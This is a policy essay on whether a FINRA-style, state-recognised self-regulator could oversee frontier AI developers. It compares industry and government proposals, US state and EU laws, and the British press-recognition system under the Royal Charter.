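# State-recognised independent self-regulators as a model for frontier AI oversight

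## What a state-recognised self-regulator is and what it would oversee

A state-recognised self-regulator is a body outside government that, with the state's formal approval, sets rules for the firms or professionals in one field and checks that they follow them. Such bodies regulate lawyers in England and Wales and brokers in the United States. British newspapers can choose to join one, but most have chosen not to. In 2026, several Americans in industry and policy research proposed this arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

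The arrangement has three levels. The recogniser, at the top, is the state or a special body acting under its authority. It decides whether a would-be regulator meets set criteria. This decision is called recognition, though statutes also call it registration, designation, approval or licensing. The self-regulator, in the middle, writes rules, inspects firms or hears complaints about them, and penalises breaches. The firms, at the bottom, normally pay for the self-regulator's work. Some governments also give an agency continuing power over the self-regulator's rules and decisions, which makes that agency a supervisor. In American securities trading, the supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the self-regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and the firms are more than 3,000 broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves.

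A trade association with its own code has only the lower two levels. The AI industry already has a body of this kind, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it. Thomas wants to turn the Forum into a regulator and says it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Because membership is voluntary, a member that dislikes what the others agree can leave.

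Regulation by a state agency lacks the middle level. New York, for example, is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the state's new AI safety law. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that the largest developers will share the cost of this work, but industry money does not by itself make a body a self-regulator. The office is part of the state, and any regulations it adopts are state regulations.

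Like a self-regulator, an auditor hired by a firm is private and expert, but it works under a contract with that firm and makes no rules for the industry. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026 the company brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside, under protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors can find fault with OpenAI but cannot bind it, and they have no authority over competitors that have not invited them. The independent verification organisation (IVO), which appears in several American bills and in a Californian law of 2026, is a hybrid in which the state licenses or designates the auditor.

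### Who must join, and how closely the state watches

Existing self-regulators differ most in whether firms must join and in how closely the state supervises the body after recognising it. The state may supervise each rule, or only check at intervals that the body still meets the criteria for recognition.

The British press system is voluntary, and the state checks regulators only at intervals. The system grew out of the Leveson Inquiry, which was set up after journalists were found to have hacked people's phones. A 2013 Royal Charter provided for a Press Recognition Panel, which reviews a recognised regulator every few years but does not approve its code line by line or rule on complaints. Impress, the only regulator to gain recognition, did so in 2016. Most national newspapers belong to a rival, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which has not sought recognition.

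Broker-dealers must belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The SEC must approve substantial changes to FINRA's rules after public comment, a process that Thomas says often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days.

The legal regulators of England and Wales resemble FINRA. The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers. A lawyer generally needs authorisation from one of these bodies to do reserved work such as conducting litigation. The Legal Services Board oversees both bodies under the Legal Services Act 2007 and must approve changes to their rules unless it has exempted those changes.

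The last two cases combine compulsion with close supervision because a body that can end someone's career holds something very like state power, and governments are reluctant to hand that over without supervising how it is used. In the United States, a constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine bars a private body from exercising government power unless a public agency keeps authority over it. With newspapers, the danger is too much supervision, since a government that approved each of their rules would come close to deciding what they print.

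A compulsory system can also let companies choose between regulators. A company that wants to list its shares can choose among stock exchanges with different rulebooks, all overseen by the SEC, whereas a broker-dealer has only FINRA.

### What a safety framework contains

A self-regulator for frontier AI could start from the safety frameworks that developers already publish. California's statute defines these as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". In a framework, a company commits to test its models for specified dangerous capabilities and, if it finds them, not to proceed without specified safeguards.

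The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to harm, and the safeguards must also cover development because the model could be dangerous before release. Staff assess a model's level with automated tests and, where needed, closer studies with experts.

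An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the test results and proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 its model Astra met the higher threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity, the first model to which the company had given that designation. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier judged that the model might reach this level, and it ran further evaluations before concluding that it had. The finding triggered stronger safeguards, as the framework requires. This is a fair example of a framework working as intended,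 although OpenAI wrote the threshold, assessed the model and chose the response.

A company can also change its own framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead, and that OpenAI shortened its safety testing before release. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing its framework for this. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at three stages: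 isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. A regulator that looked only at releases would therefore miss much of what OpenAI now treats as risky.

### Which laws require one

Frameworks were voluntary until California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The term covers a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, and has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations,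 outside assessment, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the company's own internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

All this concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape from control.

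SB 53 lets the developer decide where thresholds lie and which safeguards are good enough. The state can then penalise it for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and it empowers government to verify what they claim. The weakness is that a company can make modest promises that are easy to keep. A self-regulator with a common rulebook could fill this gap.

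New York's RAISE Act copies the duty almost word for word, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. It is not yet in force, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists the provision as effective on 1 January 2027. Some press reports in November 2026 treated the law as already in effect, probably because the state had just opened its registration portal. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the portal and a new enforcement unit as preparations for the January date. Davis Polk puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

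Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar act in July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, a provision Edinger (2026) highlighted before the signing in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. However, the state did not set up a system for licensing those auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The same analysis describes a discussion draft in Congress that would write a similar framework duty into federal law and block state laws on AI model development for three years.

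The European Union achieves a similar result differently, by combining a law with a voluntary code of practice. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The code sets out how to do this. Providers that sign it commit to a written safety framework, which they must share with the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

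The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information and access to a model, require mitigation, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

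In early December 2026, the Californian and European duties are in force and those of New York and Illinois are weeks or months away. None of these laws puts a self-regulator in charge of the frameworks. California may move away from letting companies set their own terms. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state itself set baseline standards and require independent testing. These proposals would need further action to become binding.

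### The case for a self-regulator, and the worry

The usual first argument for putting a private body between the state and the developers is expertise. Thomas argues that the details a regulator needs, such as training methods and test results, are either trade secrets or knowledge in the heads of insiders. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) are far warier of industry control, but they agree that the skill to test frontier models is concentrated in the private sector. A body funded by industry fees can offer market wages to attract experts, which government salary rules prevent agencies from doing. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

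A self-regulator can also change its rules faster than a legislature can. A legislature that wrote today's tests into a statute would have to amend it with each generation of models, while FINRA's rule changes take effect immediately or within months, depending on which of two routes it uses. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, starts from the same premise about pace but concludes, more modestly, that mandated transparency should come first.

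Independence from politicians matters most for the press, which has to report on them. For AI, the argument is more about stability, because a body with its own fee income does not depend on Congress for money each year. But that independence is limited, because a government agency has final authority in any design like FINRA's.

Thomas also argues that a compulsory body would stop developers from undercutting each other on safety. Rivals that agree to slow down or test longer risk breaking antitrust law, but a statute can permit them to coordinate under supervision. The argument holds only if membership is compulsory, because the least careful developer could stay out of a voluntary body.

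The worry about self-regulators is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A self-regulator is prone to capture by design, because the firms pay for it, supply much of the knowledge it relies on, and often provide some of its board members. Nguyen and colleagues see the closest parallel in the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and whose reputations suffered badly in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against capture by having more public governors than industry governors on its board, but the same article reports continuing concern that conflicts of interest among the public members can shift the board's priorities over time.

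The problem may be worse in AI because the regulator would have so few members. FINRA has thousands, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen, each rich and politically connected. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, but argues that a handful of companies is also easier to watch, and that technology firms already shape policy through hidden lobbying. He would give each developer a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and have developers second staff to the committees that write audit rules. Nguyen and colleagues would bar any AI company money from the process that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean.

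## The plans for a frontier AI self-regulator

Between April and July 2026, a Harvard law student, Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary each backed a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA. All four want a body outside government, overseen by a federal agency. They differ on, or do not address, which agency that should be, whether developers must join from the start, and what happens to a developer that fails the body's tests.

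### Thomas's proposal, in April and in July

Mark Thomas, a law student, published the earliest of these plans in April. Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulator. Every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join and pay fees. The agency would have the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties.

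In Thomas's example, a developer's model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. The developer must run a specified series of further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the Forum fails to act, an agency with enforcement powers like the SEC's could sue to have the model suspended. The worst offenders could lose the right to operate.

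Thomas revised much of this in July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The biggest change concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for the government. In April he wanted a new agency to draw on CAISI's expertise but leave its existing work alone. He now proposes splitting CAISI and turning the part that tests models before release into the supervisor. A new agency could take years to set up, and Thomas argues that it would be no freer of politics than a department because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He looks to the self-regulator's board for independence instead.

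Membership would cover anyone with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law. The supervisor would control this threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Thomas does not leave this to the self-regulator because established companies would gain from setting the threshold in their own favour. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Businesses that deploy open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would answer directly to the supervisor. Thomas also dropped the idea of giving each developer a permanent board seat and replaced the developers' fees with a levy on companies that supply computing power.

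The self-regulator's staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models intended only for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The supervisor could order the self-regulator to propose a rule on a given topic by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. Without that threat, Thomas expects the self-regulator to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

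### Google's FARO

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It doesn't settle which department would supervise FARO, but lists Commerce, Treasury and Energy as possibilities. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google thinks training compute is a poor measure of danger but would accept 10^26 operations as an initial threshold. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would then quickly replace it with a measure of what a model can do, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Industry would fund FARO, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives.

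FARO would at first hold developers only to their own promises. Each would publish a safety framework, have outside auditors check once a year that it had followed the framework, and attest to this before releasing a materially new model. Audits against common technical standards would begin once FARO had adopted some. Google's plan would therefore add an outside check to a duty like California's, but would not at first require more of the frameworks themselves. The public would see little of that check, because the auditor's report would go to FARO in confidence. The company could propose corrections before the auditor finalised the report.

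It is unclear how binding Google means FARO to be. The company compares it to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, announced "independent, voluntary audits". Google names no penalty for a developer that fails one. It also picks some odd precedents. It lists the American Medical Association, for example, but state boards decide who may practise medicine.

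### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He also cites FINRA, but he would start by testing companies' models, whereas Google would start by auditing their procedures. He asks developers to share each frontier model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

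The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would at first write them in consultation with developers, but later write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money. The essay does not specify which agency would oversee the body. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that independent members should make up most of the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He wanted the body running before the end of the year.

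Hassabis would let the body choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model is "frontier-class". A body funded by the leading developers would then decide which of their rivals it regulates. Thomas wants to avoid this conflict of interest by having the supervisor set the threshold. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which would need an antitrust exemption like the one Thomas proposes.

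The proposal drew praise from people who rarely agree, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The scheme starts out voluntary, so their praise is weak evidence that they would accept a compulsory one.

### The Bessent plan

The Trump administration had its own reasons to want a regular procedure. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar order, agreed to launch its model GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

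Nguyen and colleagues note that Bloomberg revealed the government's own plan three days after Hassabis's essay. Bloomberg's story, reprinted by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cites anonymous sources who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Financial firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks would help set the safety standards alongside the technology companies.

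Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. Thomas sees the SEC as a mixed choice because it has more experience supervising self-regulators than any other agency but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model poses cyber or biological dangers.

| Plan | Who recognises or supervises | Who must join | Who governs | Who pays | What it may order |
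|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new agency, which recognises the Frontier Model Forum | Developers above set levels of compute, revenue and research spending | One director per developer, plus independent directors | Developers, through fees | Tests and safeguards before release; fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating |
| Thomas, July | A new supervisor built from part of CAISI | Anyone with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations; foreign developers follow the rules but cannot vote | Independent majority, with elected industry directors | Compute providers, through a levy | Audits, tests before public or internal use, stricter monitoring; the supervisor handles suspensions and large fines |
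| Google | A federal agency, possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Developers of frontier models, though Google's announcement calls the audits voluntary | Independent and industry directors | Industry | Published frameworks, annual audits, attestation before release; no stated penalties |
| Hassabis | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Mostly industry | Voluntary tests at first; later, no US deployment for a model that fails |
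| Bessent, from Claims Journal | The SEC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Safety vetting of models, details unknown |

### The alternative: a government agency

OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own plans in June. Both companies wanted Congress to give the central role to a government body, and neither asked for a self-regulator.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI a permanent institution with its own statutory powers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess the dangers and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. Large developers would also pay for an independent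 third-party audit each year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review their technical work.

OpenAI's plan differs from an SRO because the industry would have no common body that writes and enforces rules. Developers would instead deal with a state evaluator and private assessors. Although it uses a government agency, the plan would leave developers freer than Thomas's, because his self-regulator could suspend a model and OpenAI's agency could not.

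Anthropic's proposal is tougher than OpenAI's because it would let the government block or reverse a deployment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critical commentary on OpenAI's paper, contrasts the two companies on this point. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models on more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Google, by contrast, would keep the audit reports confidential.

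Under one of the options that Anthropic sets out, the agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the risk assessment or the evaluation found that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

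The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency that can block releases from the first day, but the framework itself says that governments could begin with a lighter approach.

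Anthropic's plan still relies heavily on private evaluators' judgement, because the agency is not allowed to act on its own view of a model and so depends on what they find. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random. This state oversight of private evaluators resembles the licensing of verifiers in California's SB 813, but the evaluators would not write the industry's rules.

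Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set the standards as well. Its August blueprint (ARI 2026) calls on the federal government to hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum federal standards. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but the federal minimum would close the main gap in California's SB 53 without creating a self-regulator.

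ARI also argues that the government already controls releases, but without rules. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the June interventions "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A statute with published criteria would therefore restrain officials as well as developers. Other governments are also moving towards direct regulation. In November, California's governor recommended state baseline standards and Australia announced an AI safety regulator.

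Thomas accepts that, in theory, Congress could give a government agency every advantage of an SRO. It could let the agency pay market salaries, collect fees from industry, make rules faster than usual and seat industry experts on its committees. But he objects that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

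The argument about pay is serious but not decisive. OpenAI's blueprint proposes giving CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme, so there is a precedent for recruiting faster and paying more, though not for paying $1 million. Thomas's realism about Congress also counts against his own plan, because a compulsory SRO needs a statute too. The stronger argument for the direct regulator is that it avoids the conflict of interest that arises when the industry runs the regulator or writes the standards. However, the direct regulator may lack the staff to do the job.

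### How the federal route stalled

The federal government had adopted neither kind of plan by September. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create one, but the draft stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by Li Jia (李佳) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Both articles draw on the same story in The Information, an American technology publication, and both explanations could be true.

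According to Li, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the White House was not pushing for new AI rules. Trump was dismissing warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes".

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to create the standards body themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier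 AI (SAFA).

The companies have publicly confirmed much less than that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement of 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. The name, the timetable, the absence of government oversight and the candidates for its top posts all come from anonymous sources.

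### What SAFA would do, and what is undecided

Li lists four intended tasks for SAFA. It would support third-party testing before developers deploy a model, and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would spell out how each company should carry out its existing voluntary safety commitments. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and certify those who meet them.

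The companies had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but part of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to do additional testing. Nobody had decided how the two would divide the work. Stan adds that the plan's enforcement powers remained unspecified, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored a SAFA standard.

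SAFA's membership was also undecided. As in Hassabis's plan, SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would be shut out of writing the standards. Before the name SAFA became public, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He sees the dispute as being about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

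The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and other senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not approached everyone on the list. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from another Chinese financial news site, says that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. As of the last detailed reports, in late September, SAFA had not announced a chief executive, published a list of members or set a firm launch date.

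### The missing feature

SAFA would certify auditors and do much of what a state-recognised self-regulator does. Its founders modelled it on FINRA, but SAFA would have no body above it to recognise or certify it.

SAFA would also lack compulsory membership and a supervisor like the SEC. The British press regulator Impress has neither, but it is still recognised because the Press Recognition Panel examined it against published criteria and can withdraw its status. Nobody would have that power over SAFA, so outsiders could only complain if the founders weakened a standard or filled the board with their own people.

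Hiring former officials or appointing a majority of independent directors might make SAFA more trustworthy. Neither would supply the missing feature, because the founders would make those choices and could reverse them.

The government could give SAFA's standards official standing without waiting for Congress. In July, Thomas suggested that the president set up a provisional self-regulator, protected from antitrust claims, under the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies. The body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that followed the approved standards, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply. Binding rules and compulsory membership would still need a statute.

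## How the state grants, reviews and withdraws recognition

Unlike SAFA, a British press regulator can apply to the Press Recognition Panel for recognition, under a procedure the three main political parties agreed in 2013. Only one regulator has ever gone through it, but its steps and criteria are unusually explicit, which makes it a good benchmark for the newer American schemes.

### From the Leveson Inquiry to the Royal Charter

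Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who led the inquiry into phone hacking, published his report on 29 November 2012. He wanted publishers to set up a regulator independent of themselves and the government, and he wanted a separate body to certify it. The preamble to the *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) records his advice that the certifying body should not regulate the press. The UK government's *Information note on draft Royal Charter* (2013) explains that judges needed a permanent recognition process they could rely on, because Leveson wanted a publisher's membership of the regulator to count in court.

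Leveson had suggested legislation, with the broadcasting regulator Ofcom as the recogniser. Ministers preferred a Royal Charter, a document the monarch issues on ministers' advice to create a body such as a university. The newspapers petitioned for a charter of their own, and in October 2013 a committee of the Privy Council, which advises the monarch, declined to recommend it. According to the culture ministry's *Explanatory Note Final Draft Royal Charter* (DCMS, 2013), the committee thought that two matters in the newspapers' draft, arbitration and the standards code, deserved another look. The main concession that followed was small. Inforrm's *Cross Party Royal Charter final version published* (2013) reports that the Panel could now let a regulator excuse local and regional publishers from arbitration if it caused them serious financial harm.

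The Charter dates from 30 October 2013. Ministers can normally have a charter amended easily. To prevent that, any change to this one needs the support of two-thirds of those voting in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025). Neither politicians nor publishers choose the Panel's board.

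The lock protects the recogniser but not the incentives to use it. In 2024 Parliament left the Charter untouched but repealed, by ordinary majority, the court-costs rule that would have pushed publishers to join a recognised regulator. An American recogniser for AI would have even less protection, because Congress can rewrite an agency's statute by ordinary legislation and the president can now dismiss the agency's head.

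### The 29 criteria

A press regulator must meet every one of the criteria in the Charter's third schedule. The numbering runs only to 23 because several have lettered additions. They fall into seven groups:

- Appointments (criteria 1 to 5). A panel independent of the industry and the government nominates the chair and, with the chair, the other board members. The board must accept the nominations. Most members must be independent of the press, and no serving editor, MP or minister may sit.
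- Funding (6). The industry and the board agree a settlement for four or five years, well in advance, and the board certifies that the budget is adequate.
- The code (7 to 8D). The board adopts it. Serving editors may advise but do not have the deciding voice. The code must cover journalists' conduct, privacy and accuracy, and take account of freedom of speech.
- Complaints (9 to 17). Publishers deal with complaints first. The regulator then decides unresolved ones free of charge and can dictate where a correction appears, but it cannot stop anyone from publishing.
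- Investigations and sanctions (18 to 21). The regulator can investigate serious or systemic breaches on its own initiative, and fine a publisher up to 1 percent of the publication's turnover, with a ceiling of £1 million.
- Arbitration (22). People with a legal claim against a publisher get a cheap alternative to court.
- Membership (23). Any publisher can join on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

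Most of the press criteria would carry over to AI if "serving editor" were replaced with "employee of a developer". The criteria cover a regulator's structure and powers but let it write its own detailed rules. This approach suits the press because the state has good reason to stay out of decisions about content.

Two gaps would matter more in AI. The Charter relies heavily on complaints. People usually know when a newspaper has misreported them, but nobody outside an AI developer knows when its staff have skipped a test for biological risk. An AI version would therefore need much stronger criteria on access and inspection. It would also need a criterion on technical competence, because a lay panel can read a sample of complaint files and judge whether the regulator handled them fairly, but it could not judge an evaluation of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities in the same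 way.

### Impress in court and under review

The Panel began work in November 2014 and recognised Impress on 25 October 2016. The News Media Association (NMA), which represents newspaper publishers, asked the High Court (2017) to quash the decision, arguing that the Panel had misread the Charter and that Impress did not meet the criteria. Impress regulated only small publishers and took most of its money from an outside benefactor.

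The court dismissed the claim. It found no error in how the Panel had treated Impress's minimal industry support, third-party funding, or independence and impartiality, according to the Law Gazette's *R (on the application of News Media Association) v Press Recognition Panel* (2017). The NMA appealed, then withdrew and paid the Panel's costs. In its response to the judgment, *NMA Responds to High Court Judgement on Judicial Review*, the NMA said that no significant publisher had joined Impress and that none would. No national newspaper has since joined.

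The Panel was legally right to recognise the regulator, even though most of the industry had not joined it. The Charter does not make recognition depend on how many publishers join, and the Panel may not add that condition. It can only report to Parliament that the system does not cover all significant publishers, which it has done. If the criteria for an AI regulator included a minimum market share, the largest developers could block recognition of any body they disliked by refusing to join it. Compulsory membership avoids this problem but requires a statute and a supervisor.

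The Press Recognition Panel reviews a recognised regulator after two years and then every three years. Impress passed its reviews in 2019, 2022 and 2025. *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025) describes the most recent one. Impress submitted evidence, mainly on what had changed. The Panel's staff invited comments from the public and from member publishers, and made two visits to read case files and other documents. They then wrote an assessment of each criterion. The board discussed these assessments with Impress's representatives present before reaching its own view.

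The Press Recognition Panel's board asked, among other things, how Impress kept its code current on AI and how it would fund two new subsidiaries. The board decided on 22 April 2025 that Impress still met all 29 criteria. A member of the public had emailed to allege that Impress had mishandled a complaint, and staff had not yet examined the evidence. The board went ahead because it could open a separate review if the allegation proved sound. The next scheduled review starts in November 2028, according to the Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

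Three years is a long time between reviews for AI. A developer could release several generations of models in that time, and a verifier's once-demanding tests could become useless. The state would therefore have to rely mainly on its power to open a review at any time.

The Panel can withdraw recognition if a regulator no longer meets the criteria, or if the Panel lacks the information to tell. It must give at least three months' written notice. The second ground is well drafted because a regulator gains nothing by withholding information. But withdrawal is an all-or-nothing penalty, and the Panel has never used it. Withdrawing Impress's recognition would leave Britain with no recognised press regulator.

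### Recognition in securities, law and health care

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a body that wants to regulate broker-dealers registers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a national securities association. The SEC publishes the application and must, within 90 days, either grant it or open proceedings on whether to refuse. To grant registration, it must find that the association can enforce the law and its own rules against its members, that members have a fair say in choosing its directors, and that its rules guard against fraud without burdening competition more than necessary.

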